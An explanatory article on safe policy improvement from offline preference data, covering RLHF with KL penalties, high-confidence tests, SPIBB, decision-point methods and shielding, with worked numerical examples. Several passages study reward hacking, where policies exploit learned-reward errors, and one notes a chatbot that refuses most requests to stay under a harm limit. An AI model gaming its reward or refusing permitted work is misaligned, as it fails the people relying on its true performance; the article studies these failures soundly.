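# Safe policy improvement from offline preference data: the methods and how their safety is tested

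## What does it mean to improve a policy safely from a fixed set of preferences?

Safe policy improvement means replacing one decision rule, or policy, with another while keeping the chance that the new one is worse below a chosen limit. The problem is part of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. In the offline version, the program has only a fixed set of recorded data and cannot try out actions before choosing the new policy. Preference data consist of pairs of behaviours, with the one that somebody preferred marked in each pair, and include no rewards.

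Engineers use preference data when nobody can specify a satisfactory reward by hand, and they work offline when a bad trial would be expensive or dangerous. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, defined the problem precisely for data with recorded rewards. Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025), in *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, extended it to preferences, arguing that conventional preference learning methods do not guarantee performance and too often return poor policies.

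### Policies, returns and recorded comparisons

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a robot arm opening a drawer, the situation is the position of the arm and the drawer, and the action is the next small movement. Each step earns a reward, a number that rates how well it went. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode, which here is one attempt to open the drawer. Later rewards are often discounted, so they count for less. Because returns vary between attempts, the performance of a policy π is defined as its expected return, J(π).

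Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, built this example in a simulator. They trained a policy to imitate ten scripted demonstrations, and it opened the drawer in all ten test runs. That policy can serve as the baseline policy, whose performance any replacement must at least match. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the recorded data. Here it differed from the baseline because Bakshi and Bose added 100 runs in which they disturbed the imitating policy's actions with random noise. They then watched pairs of 50-step clips side by side and marked the better one, or "can't tell". This produced a preference dataset, a fixed set of pairs with a label on each. One of the two researchers labelled 300 pairs.

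A language model is also a policy. The situation is the prompt and the action is the whole response, so each episode has one step and the return equals the reward. The baseline is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, which is training on prompts with good example answers. If that model wrote the responses that people compared, it is also the behaviour policy. When a company reuses old comparisons to improve a newer model, the baseline and the behaviour policy are different models.

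In both examples the true reward represents what the labellers want, and the dataset does not contain it. Bakshi and Bose's robot ran in a simulator, so they could compute a true return, which makes their results checkable.

### The standard route from comparisons to a new policy

To get from labels to rewards, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt x and two responses y⁺ and y⁻, it gives the probability that a labeller prefers y⁺ as

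P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the unobserved true reward and σ is the logistic function. When two responses have equal rewards, a labeller prefers each with a probability of 50%. The probability of preferring the higher-reward response is 73% when the rewards differ by 1 and 88% when they differ by 2. Labellers can therefore contradict themselves, but they do so less often as the gap widens. For clips of robot behaviour, the sum of the rewards over each clip replaces r(x, y).

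Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on this assumption in two stages, which Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set out for language models. Engineers first fit a reward model r̂, a neural network that scores responses, by choosing the parameters under which the recorded labels are most probable. They then train the policy π to maximise

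E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The expectation is over prompts and the policy's own responses. The reference policy π₀ is the baseline, normally the fine-tuned model from which training starts. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over responses that π produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours responses that π₀ would rarely give. β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀. The policy generates new responses during this stage, but only the reward model scores them, so the human data stay fixed.

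The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty: a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

### Why the penalty does not guarantee improvement

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

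π₀(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y) / β).

So an error in r̂ directly affects the policy, and a small β magnifies the effect. Suppose the reference policy gives a sound answer (true reward 1) 99% of the time and a flawed one (true reward 0) 1% of the time, but the reward model wrongly scores the flawed answer half a point above the sound one. With β = 0.1, the odds of the flawed answer rise by a factor of e⁵, about 148, and its probability goes from 1% to 60%. The average true reward drops from 0.99 to 0.40. The objective still improves, because the average learned score rises by about 0.30 and the penalty subtracts only 0.21.

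Raising β to 1 brings the flawed answer down to 1.6%, so the policy is now only slightly worse than the one it replaces. When the reward model ranks the answers in the wrong order, as it does here, a stronger penalty reduces the loss but cannot turn it into a gain.

*ARMOR* (2026), a paper on stabilising reinforcement learning for language models, describes a related weakness. The KL term penalises a policy for producing responses that are unlikely under the reference policy, but not for dropping good responses that the reference policy gives. A policy can therefore collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty if the reference policy already produces them occasionally. In that work, an extreme penalty suppressed the instability, but training then stagnated.

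The drawer experiment shows the same trade-off. Bakshi and Bose used a planner instead of training a new policy. The planner sampled 256 variations on the imitating policy's next movements, scored them with the learned reward, and weighted them by the solution of the same KL-penalised objective. With a weak penalty and the reward model from 300 human-labelled pairs, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, and the true return was 216, compared with 898 for the imitating policy. With a strong penalty, the planner opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but its return of 851 was no better than it achieved by averaging its samples without using their scores. The same planner reached 1,090 when given the true reward, so improvement was possible.

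That reward model had ordered 97% of held-out pairs correctly, the best figure for any scorer in the study. High accuracy on recorded pairs evidently did not extend to the plans that the planner ranked highest. The human-label result comes from two labellers, small networks and a simulated arm, so it shows that the failure can happen but gives little evidence of how often.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) tested penalties more widely in *Correlated Proxies*. They define reward hacking as optimising a proxy reward, one that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, and ending up with less true reward than the base policy. Safe policy improvement is supposed to make this rare. Training without a penalty led to reward hacking in all five of their test environments. A KL penalty on actions helped a great deal, raising the true reward above the base policy's in traffic control, a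 small gridworld and an RLHF task. In the RLHF task, the score was 16.81 with the penalty, 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 without a penalty.

In a simulator of insulin dosing, however, training with the same penalty produced a policy slightly worse than the base policy, and in a pandemic simulator the penalty made almost no difference. These results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward in each case, which someone with only preference data could not identify. The insulin case also shows how a KL penalty can fail in tasks with many steps, because small changes to the usual doses can add up to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for such tasks almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a lower bound on improvement. They obtain a bound by instead penalizing the χ² divergence between the situations and actions that the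 new and base policies encounter, but the strength of that bound depends on how closely the learned and true rewards correlate, which a user would have to know or estimate.

### The guarantee

A guarantee has to concern true performance. Write D for the preference dataset, A for the algorithm and A(D) for the policy that it returns. The requirement is

Pr( J(A(D)) < J(π₀) ) ≤ δ,

where π₀ is the baseline and the user chooses δ, for instance 0.05. Some versions tolerate a stated margin below J(π₀). Brunskill (2019), in *Lecture 15*, of a Stanford course, writes the condition the other way round, as a probability of at least 1 − δ that the new policy is no worse, and adds that it must not depend on how well anyone has tuned the algorithm's settings. Tse and colleagues adopt this form for preference data and let the user pick any initial policy as the baseline.

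The probability is over datasets. D is random because collecting the data again would produce different behaviours and labels, and A(D) is random because it depends on D. If a thousand teams each collected their own dataset in the same way and ran the algorithm with δ = 0.05, we would expect at most about 50 of them to get a policy worse than the baseline.

J already averages over episodes, so this probability does not describe individual episodes. A robot policy can have a higher expected return than the baseline and still fail to open the drawer on a particular attempt, and an improved language model can still answer a particular prompt badly. The formula also does not limit how much worse the policy can be in the cases where it falls below the baseline.

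An algorithm that always returns the baseline meets the requirement, because its performance equals J(π₀). Practical methods use this as a fallback. The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues can return "No Solution Found" when the evidence is insufficient, and Chittepu and colleagues count that result as safe because the user can go back to the base model. A safe method is therefore not guaranteed to improve on the baseline, and its usefulness depends on how often it can return a new policy.

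### Two meanings of "safe"

In the formula above, safe means no worse than a baseline. Other work uses "safe" to mean that expected harm stays within a fixed limit. Chittepu and colleagues, for example, train a cost model to score how harmful a response is, and require that the expected cost be at most a threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ. They aim to make the policy as helpful as possible within that limit.

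The two conditions have a similar form, but a policy can meet one and fail the other. A chatbot that refuses most requests may keep its expected harm under any reasonable limit yet be much less useful than the model it replaced. A model can also improve on a harmful baseline and still exceed the limit. What follows is mainly about the first meaning of safety, that the new policy is no worse than the baseline. The second matters chiefly because it uses some of the same statistical tools.

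### An example with ten comparisons

In a simple example, there is one situation with two actions, A and B. The baseline always takes A, and the dataset holds ten independent comparisons of the two. B's true probability of winning each comparison is 45%, which under the Bradley-Terry model puts its reward about 0.2 below A's, so switching to B would be a mistake.

The natural rule of switching to B whenever it wins a majority of the ten comparisons (at least six) can choose the worse action. If B's true win rate is 45%, the binomial distribution gives it six or more wins in about 26% of datasets.

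A safer rule sets the required number of wins using the borderline case, in which A and B are equally good and each comparison is a coin toss. B then wins eight or more comparisons with probability 5.5%, slightly above a 5% limit, and nine or more with probability 1.1%. Requiring nine wins therefore keeps the error below 5% in the borderline case and whenever B is worse than A, because a worse B reaches nine wins even less often. However, the rule often rejects a better B. If B has a 70% chance of winning each comparison, it reaches nine wins only about 15% of the time.

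| Rule | Chance of switching if B truly wins 45% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch at 6 or more wins | 26% | 38% | 85% |
| Switch at 9 or more wins | 0.5% | 1.1% | 15% |

A method's failure rate over many such datasets is the share of independent runs in which it returns a policy that breaks its safety condition. Its acceptance rate is the share in which it returns a new policy instead of the baseline or no solution. In the 45% column, every switch to a new policy is a failure, so the two rates are equal. In the 70% column, no switch is a failure, so the failure rate is zero and the figures are acceptance rates.

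The failure rate counts all runs, including those that kept the baseline. Under the nine-win rule, a B that wins 45% is accepted in only about one run in 220, but in that run the new policy is worse than the baseline. The share of accepted policies that are improvements depends partly on how many of the proposed policies were good to begin with, so a small δ does not mean that this share is 95%.

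More data eases the conflict between the two rates. With 100 comparisons, a threshold of 59 wins keeps the error at the borderline to 4.4%. A B that truly wins 70% of comparisons then passes about 99% of the time, but one that wins 55% passes in only about a quarter of datasets. In this example, winning more than half the comparisons is equivalent to having the higher reward, but this need not hold when comparing whole policies.

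## How is improvement guaranteed when rewards are recorded?

The dataset in the example with ten comparisons contained direct trials of both actions, but trials of a new policy are rarely available. An algorithm has to estimate the new policy's performance from episodes that the behaviour policy produced. When those episodes include rewards, it can obtain a guarantee in three established ways: by testing the new policy on held-out data, by maximising its worst-case gain over the baseline, or by copying the baseline wherever there is little data. Methods for preference data draw on all three.

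### Testing a candidate on held-out data

The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues uses one-fifth of the recorded episodes to choose a single candidate policy and the rest for a safety test. The test computes a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance, and the algorithm returns the candidate only if this bound reaches a target set by the user. A user who wants a policy no worse than the baseline sets the target to the baseline's performance.

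The split prevents a multiple-comparisons problem. If an algorithm tested two bad policies on the same data, each with a 5% chance of passing by mistake, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 10%. A search through thousands of policies would be far less reliable. Testing one candidate, once, on data not used to choose it keeps the chance of a mistaken pass at 5%.

The test relies on importance sampling, which reweights recorded episodes to represent a policy that did not produce them. For an episode with return R, in which the behaviour policy π_b took action a_t in state s_t at each step t (a state is the formal term for a situation), the estimate of the candidate π's performance is

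X = R · w, where w = ∏ₜ π(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t).

The weight w is the probability of the episode under the candidate divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. The environment's probabilities appear in both and cancel, so the method needs no model of the environment. The average of X over many episodes is an unbiased estimate of J(π), as long as the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the candidate might take. Otherwise the estimate is too low, because Thomas and colleagues rescale returns to between 0 and 1 and the missing episodes could only have raised it.

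An example task has one state and two actions, a with a reward of 0.5 and b with a reward of 1. The behaviour policy, which is also the baseline, picks a with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2, so its performance is 0.6. The candidate reverses these probabilities and has a performance of 0.9. Each recorded a gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each recorded b a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted return is 0.125 in 80% of episodes and 4 in the other 20%. Its mean is 0.9, which matches the candidate's performance, but its standard deviation is 1.55, even though no actual return exceeds 1.

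A one-sided Student's t-test turns such data into a lower bound by subtracting t · s/√n from the sample mean, where s is the sample standard deviation, n is the number of test episodes and t is about 1.7 for 95% confidence. If the sample mean and standard deviation equal their true values, the candidate passes with 100 test episodes, because the bound is about 0.64 and the target is 0.6, but fails with 25, because the bound drops to about 0.37.

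Real samples vary around the true values. Whether the candidate passes here depends on the number of b's in the data, and the binomial distribution gives it about a 64% chance with 100 episodes and 22% with 25. So even with 100 episodes, the test rejects the candidate more than a third of the time, although the candidate is 50% better than the baseline.

### Choosing the confidence bound

The t-test treats the average of the weighted returns as normally distributed, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues also offer a bound that does not need this assumption, a concentration inequality. It caps each X at a value c and computes

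mean of min(X, c) − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − s_c · √(2 · ln(2/δ) / n),

where s_c is the standard deviation of the capped values. Capping can only lower the mean, so the bound stays valid, and it limits the influence of a few enormous weights. The algorithm picks c using one-twentieth of the test data and computes the bound on the remainder.

Avoiding the assumption requires much more data. The table gives both bounds for the two-action task, where the target is 0.6. The calculation again sets the sample mean and spread to their true values, and it leaves out the small share of data used to choose c.

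| Test episodes | t-test bound | Concentration bound |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.37 | below 0 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

The t-test needs about 75 episodes to approve this candidate, and the concentration inequality needs about 400. A third option is a bootstrap, which resamples the data 2,000 times to estimate how the average varies and corrects for its skew. Thomas and colleagues call their algorithm safe only when it uses the concentration inequality, and "semi-safe" when it uses the t-test or the bootstrap.

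They checked the three bounds on samples of 20 to 2,000 numbers from a skewed distribution resembling weighted returns, with 100,000 trials. A correct 95% bound should exceed the true mean in at most 5% of trials. The concentration inequality's bound never exceeded it. The t-test's bound was too cautious with small samples, exceeding the mean in fewer than 5% of trials, but its rate approached 5% with larger ones. The bootstrap's rate stayed near 5% at all sample sizes. They tested only one distribution and warn that the t-test and the bootstrap could exceed the 5% limit on others.

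Long episodes are harder for every version because the weights multiply. If the two policies in the example made ten such choices in a row, an episode of ten b's would have a weight of 4¹⁰, about a million, and would occur about once in ten million episodes. Most datasets would contain none of the episodes that matter most to the estimate, so the test would usually reject the candidate, however good it was.

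### What High Confidence Policy Improvement achieved

The algorithm searches for a candidate policy that is likely to pass the test, because testing one that is bound to fail wastes the test data. For each policy it considers, it uses the training episodes to predict the lower bound that the test would give. Among the policies predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated performance. With few episodes, this search tends to find policies that look excellent on the training data but fail the test.

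Thomas and colleagues therefore added a version that mixes each proposed policy π with the initial policy π₀, as α · π + (1 − α) · π₀, and sets α by cross-validation. With α = 0.5, an action that the initial policy takes 40% of the time will be taken between 20% and 70% of the time under the mixed policy. A mistake in the search can cause the method to miss an improvement, but it does not weaken the guarantee, which depends only on the test.

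In Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, the algorithm using the concentration inequality never changed the policy when it had 50 episodes. It found improvements with 900 episodes, or with 400 when it used the mixing step. With 5,000 episodes, all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

The researchers also tested an incremental version, which runs each accepted policy and collects more episodes with it. They set δ = 0.05 and used Mountain Car, a 4 × 4 gridworld and an advertising task built on data from a Fortune 20 company. The bootstrap version found improvements after as few as 50 episodes. No run in the gridworld or the advertising task accepted a policy below the target, and the error rate in Mountain Car was under 0.6%.

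These rates are well within the 5% limit, but they are weaker evidence for an offline guarantee than they look. The advertising curves average only ten trials, and a method with a true failure rate of 20% would have no failures in ten independent trials about one time in nine. The incremental version also collects new data and reuses its test episodes, so its strict guarantee covers only the first change of policy, and only with the concentration inequality. The target was an estimate of the initial policy's performance, and the test does not account for error in that estimate.

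Researchers in digital marketing have adopted the same approach. *CSPI-MT* (2024) presents it as protection against costly changes to existing policies. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) adds "guardrail" outcomes, which a new policy must not worsen while it improves the main outcome.

Calculating any of these weights requires the probability that the behaviour policy gave to each recorded action. A company that randomises its advertisements can log these probabilities, but a hospital cannot get them from its doctors. *Policy Learning with Abstention* extends its guarantees for learning treatment rules to cases where the probabilities are unknown. It uses a doubly robust estimator, which combines estimated probabilities with a model of the outcomes.

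### Maximising the worst-case gain

The held-out test accepts or rejects the candidate policy as a whole. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, argue that this wastes information when the data are good in some states and poor in others. They want to change the policy where the evidence is strong and keep the baseline elsewhere.

Their method builds a model of the environment: a table that gives, for each state and action, the probability of each next state. Since the data are limited, the table contains errors. The method therefore considers a whole uncertainty set Ξ of models, made up of every table close enough to the estimated one. "Close enough" means that for each state s and action a, the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities add up to no more than

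e(s, a) = √( (2 / N(s, a)) · ln(|S| · |A| · 2^|S| / δ) ).

Here N(s, a) is the number of times the pair occurs in the data, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With this choice, and enough independent observations of each pair, the true model lies in Ξ with probability at least 1 − δ.

The formula requires a lot of data. In a task with 25 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 5,000 observations of a state-action pair. With 12 or fewer observations, the formula gives a value above 2, which is the largest possible difference, so it places no useful limit on the error for that pair.

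The algorithm then looks for the policy with the largest gain over the baseline π₀ in the worst model of the set:

maximise over π: min over M in Ξ of [ J(π, M) − J(π₀, M) ].

This worst-case gain cannot be negative at the optimum. The baseline is one of the policies the algorithm may choose, and its gain over itself is zero in every model. The best policy must therefore have a worst-case gain of at least zero. If the true model M* is in Ξ, the policy's real gain is one of the values over which the minimum runs, so

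J(π, M*) − J(π₀, M*) ≥ min over M in Ξ of [ J(π, M) − J(π₀, M) ] ≥ 0.

The first inequality can fail if M* lies outside Ξ. Suppose the data contain 20 crossings of a bridge without an accident, and an engineer sets the error bound so small that every model in Ξ has an accident rate below 1%. If the true rate is 10%, there is still a 12% chance of seeing 20 safe crossings. The algorithm may then compute a positive "worst-case" gain, send traffic over the bridge, and do worse than the baseline. The guarantee depends on a valid error bound, and it also assumes that the recorded states contain everything that affects what happens next.

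### Why the gain should be compared within each model

A simpler method would accept the new policy only if its lowest possible performance exceeded the baseline's highest possible performance. Petrik and colleagues give an example in which this method rejects a better policy. The new policy receives a reward of 1 on its first step, and the baseline receives 0. Both then reach the same state, where the reward is either +10 or −10, and the data are not enough to determine which. The new policy's return is therefore 11 or −9, and the baseline's is 10 or −10. The simpler method compares −9 with 10 and rejects the new policy, although it is better by exactly 1 in either case.

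Comparing a policy with the baseline within each model can also favour policies that choose at random. Suppose action A gives a reward of 3 in model 1 and 1 in model 2, action B gives 2 in both, and the baseline gets 2 in model 1 and 1 in model 2. Action A gains nothing over the baseline in model 2, and action B gains nothing in model 1, so neither guarantees an improvement. A policy that chooses A or B with equal probability gains 0.5 on average in both models.

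The drawback is that the problem is NP-hard, as Petrik and colleagues prove, so no known algorithm solves all large cases in a reasonable time. They propose an approximation that treats the transition probabilities of the baseline's own actions as exactly known. They reason that the baseline usually produced the data and so tried those actions often.

In a simulated website with customers moving between states, the approximation improved on the baseline even with few samples, whereas optimising the estimated model without regard to its errors could produce a much worse policy. The approximation also gave the best results in most settings of an energy-trading task. The website results are averages over 40 runs and the energy-trading results are averages over five, so they do not show how often a single run fell below the baseline.

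Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, point out that the approximation ignores uncertainty entirely if the baseline takes every action with some probability, because it then treats every transition as known. They add that restoring its guarantee requires a further safety test, which no policy passed in their experiments.

The exact method becomes more conservative as the uncertainty set grows, because it must allow for the most damaging combination of errors across all states at once, even if that combination is very unlikely. If no change improves on the baseline in every model in the set, the method cannot guarantee any gain and may return the baseline.

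### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues replace the hard optimisation with a simple rule called SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping). The user sets a threshold N∧, and the new policy must keep the baseline's probability for every state-action pair observed fewer than N∧ times. In each state, the algorithm moves all the remaining probability to the well-observed action with the highest estimated value. It then recalculates the values under the new policy and repeats until nothing changes.

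Suppose the baseline takes three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The data contain many examples of the first two, and the second has the higher estimated value. The third has the highest estimate, but only two observations support it. SPIBB therefore keeps the third action at its baseline probability of 0.2 and moves the first action's 0.5 to the second, which gives probabilities of 0, 0.8 and 0.2.

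In the earlier two-action task, 100 episodes would contain about 20 examples of action b. A threshold of 30 would therefore leave the baseline unchanged, while a threshold of 10 would allow a switch to b every time.

The theory begins with a case in which no copying is necessary. Write V for the largest possible absolute return, γ for the discount factor per step and ζ for the loss that the user will tolerate. Optimising the estimated model directly gives a policy at most ζ worse than the baseline, with probability at least 1 − δ, if every state-action pair occurs at least

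N∧ = (8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)) · ln(2 · |S| · |A| · 2^|S| / δ)

times. For 25 states, four actions, V = 1, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and ζ = 0.1, this comes to about eight million observations of every pair.

SPIBB's main theorem covers datasets in which some pairs fall short of the threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy π satisfies J(π) ≥ J(π₀) − ζ, where

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) · √( (2 / N∧) · ln(2 · |S| · |A| · 2^|S| / δ) ) − [ Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π₀) ].

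The term in brackets is the improvement that the estimated model predicts, so a large predicted gain reduces the margin. The user now chooses N∧, instead of the dataset determining it. A higher N∧ reduces the possible loss but makes the algorithm copy the baseline more often.

At practical thresholds, though, the theorem guarantees almost nothing. In the 25-state task with N∧ = 20, the first term is about 128, while performance can fall by at most 1. The case for SPIBB at such thresholds is therefore experimental. Laroche and colleagues used thresholds of 5 to 100 in a gridworld of this size, and average performance over the worst 1% of runs stayed at or above the baseline in nearly every setting.

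The form of the bound still suggests that SPIBB has an advantage over importance sampling in long tasks. If V is fixed, SPIBB's margin grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that the data needed for importance sampling grow exponentially with the number of steps. However, SPIBB's theorem requires a finite table of states, and importance sampling does not.

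SPIBB also needs the baseline's action probabilities, because it copies them. Its theory assumes that the baseline collected the data. A variant lets the new policy reduce the probability of rare actions but never increase it. This variant usually did better in the experiments, but the improvement theorem does not cover it.

### Changing only a few decisions

SPIBB has to copy the baseline's probabilities, which nobody can write down when the baseline is a group of doctors. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by letting the policy defer to the doctor. Its algorithm, DPRL, recommends an action in a state only if the action occurs at least N∧ times in that state and its estimated value is at least as high as the average result of the current behaviour there. States with at least one such action are the decision points. In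 all other states, DPRL returns "defer" and the doctor acts as before.

DPRL still uses the rarely visited states to estimate values. Suppose a common decision leads to hundreds of different later states, each appearing only once or twice. A method that penalises every rare state would avoid that decision. DPRL instead averages the recorded returns that followed the decision, and there may be enough of them to show that it was good.

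Sharma and colleagues prove in their 2024 preprint that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) − J(π_b) ≥ −(V / (1 − γ)) · √( (1 / N∧) · ln(C / δ) ),

where π_b also serves as the baseline and C is the number of state-action pairs with at least N∧ observations. The size of the whole state space does not appear. If the data concentrate on a few situations, C is small even when the environment is enormous.

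For the 25-state task with N∧ = 20, the upper bound on the loss is about 12 if all 100 pairs meet the threshold. This is a tenth of SPIBB's first term but still more than the largest possible loss. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 300,000, compared with 33 million for SPIBB's first term. The theory is an improvement, but a threshold of 20 or 50 still gives no useful formal guarantee.

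One test of DPRL used a 10 × 10 gridworld in which a careless expert acted optimally except in a few states, where it took the worst action 90% of the time. DPRL did well in the worst 5% of runs and matched the other methods on average. SPIBB's worst runs got worse when it had to estimate the expert's action probabilities from the data.

On intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, DPRL was the only method tested with a higher estimated value than the doctors' own behaviour. It used a threshold of 50 and deferred in more than 95% of cases, so it proposed few enough changes for a doctor to review. However, the gain is an estimate from recorded data, and nobody tried the policy on patients. The version for continuous measurements pools similar patients, which adds an error term to the bound. This term depends on how much the true values differ within each group.

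### When the baseline is itself dangerous

Copying the baseline and deferring to it both assume that its behaviour is acceptable. If the baseline sometimes drives towards a cliff and the data contain few examples of that action, SPIBB will preserve the behaviour. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) addresses this with a shield, which removes dangerous actions before policy improvement begins.

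The user supplies a list of unsafe states and a list of target states, and specifies which transitions are possible. The method then places an interval around the estimated probability of each transition. For a pair with N observations, the interval extends

√( ln(2 / δ_T) / (2N) )

on each side, where δ_T is the total permitted error divided by the number of transitions. In the smallest randomly generated tasks that Galesloot and colleagues used, with 50 states, four actions and four possible successors for each, the interval still extends 0.22 either way after 100 observations.

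For each action, the method next calculates the probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state, assuming the worst probabilities within the intervals and the safest choices afterwards. The shield blocks the action unless this probability exceeds 1 − θ, where θ is the risk that the user accepts. The method removes blocked actions from the baseline and divides their probability equally among the permitted ones. SPIBB then runs as usual, with this shielded baseline as its starting point and fallback.

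With probability at least 1 − δ, every action that the shield permits is safe in the true environment, meaning that a continuation exists with a risk of at most θ. The total risk of an episode can still exceed θ, because a policy can take several permitted risks in succession. The shield ignores risks already taken when it checks each state. In states where no action meets the threshold, the practical version permits the least dangerous actions, and the formal guarantee no longer applies.

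Shielding also changes the performance guarantee. Shielded SPIBB approximately improves on the shielded baseline, which may perform worse than the original if the shield blocks a risky but high-reward action. A user who needs the new policy to match the original baseline would have to show that separately.

Galesloot and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded methods on four simulated tasks, with 1,000 runs per experiment. The shielded versions did better with small datasets, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs, and the differences mostly disappeared as the datasets grew. The effect was largest in a simplified Pacman game with about 118,000 states, where the average of the ten worst shielded runs exceeded the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size.

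In these comparisons, the shielded methods are also given which states are unsafe and which transitions can occur. Their gains show how useful this information is when data are scarce, and someone without it could not expect the same results. In Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, the shielded policies were so cautious with little data that they avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The risk limit is also hard to set, because a value that works with wide intervals permits more dangerous actions once additional data narrow them. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield as the policy gathers new experience, which is not possible with a fixed dataset.

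## What can comparisons tell us about whether one policy beats another?

The guarantees for recorded rewards all start from measured returns. A preference dataset contains only labels, which under the Bradley-Terry model depend on differences between rewards. These differences are often enough to compare two policies, but the comparison then relies on an assumption about how people choose, as well as on data about the policies' behaviour.

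### Differences in reward without an absolute level

In the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of a label depends only on the reward difference r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻). Adding a constant c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x does not change this difference, so no number of comparisons can distinguish r from r + c. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, handle this by requiring the parameters of a linear reward to add up to zero, a convention that picks one reward function from the many that fit equally well.

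The constant does no harm when two policies answer the same prompts. Their difference in performance is

J(π) − J(π₀) = E over x of [ Σ_y (π(y | x) − π₀(y | x)) · r(x, y) ].

Each policy's probabilities add up to 1, so the constant contributes c(x) · (1 − 1) = 0, even if it varies from prompt to prompt.

Comparisons alone can't show whether a policy meets a fixed threshold, such as a limit on a learned cost. Adding 1 to the cost of every response can push a policy over the limit without changing the probability of any comparison. Checking a threshold therefore requires other information to fix the level of the cost, such as labels that mark individual responses as harmful or harmless.

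Episodes of different lengths cause a similar problem. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it opens a drawer. One policy takes 60 steps and returns −60, and another takes 100 steps and returns −100. Adding 2 points to every step changes the returns to +60 and +100, so the slower policy now looks better. If the labellers only compared 50-step clips, both versions of the reward fit their labels equally well. If the episodes were the same length, the addition would raise both returns equally and wouldn't change the ranking. Comparing clips of different lengths also solves the problem, because the constant then affects the predicted labels.

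The formula sets the scale of the reward by assuming that a difference of 1 gives the higher-reward option a 73% chance of being preferred. A tolerated loss of 0.1 is therefore measured relative to how inconsistent the labellers are.

A policy can win most comparisons and still be worse. Suppose the baseline always gives a response with reward 0, while the new policy gives a response with reward 0.5 90% of the time and a disastrous one with reward −10 the other 10%. The new policy wins about 56% of comparisons with the baseline, but its expected reward is −0.55. This is possible because performance depends on the size of the differences in reward as well as how often each policy is preferred, and win rates measure only the latter.

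### Labels, coverage and dynamics

An estimate of J(π) − J(π₀) can be wrong because there are too few labels, as in the example with ten comparisons. More labels on the same pair reduce this error.

Collecting more labels does not help evaluate a policy if the labelled answers are unlike the ones it gives. For example, we can learn little about a policy that gives rude answers from thousands of comparisons between polite ones. This problem is called poor coverage, and fixing it requires comparisons that include answers like the policy's.

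In tasks with several steps, the environment's dynamics add a further error, because even someone who knew the reward of every situation would have to predict which situations a new policy will reach. Language models mostly avoid this problem because their next state is more predictable than, for example, a robot's next position. *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen and Tan, 2024) gives the example of a model that adds "Paris" to "The capital of France is", where the next state is the longer text.

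### Fitting a reward and measuring the uncertainty

The standard way to fit a reward model to labels is maximum likelihood. If response B beats response A in 60 of 100 comparisons, the fitted difference in reward is ln(60/40), about 0.41.

Other differences explain the labels almost as well. A confidence set keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a slack ζ of the maximum:

R(D) = { r : log-likelihood of r ≥ highest log-likelihood − ζ }.

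For a single unknown difference, the usual choice for 95% confidence is ζ = 1.92. The set then runs from 0.01 to 0.81, which just excludes the possibility that A is as good as B.

A reward model with many parameters can fit chance patterns in the labels, so the slack ζ must be larger. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) make ζ proportional to ln(M/δ). Here M is a bracketing number, the number of pairs of upper and lower limits needed to enclose every preference model under consideration to within 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. For linear rewards with d features, ln M grows roughly in proportion to d.

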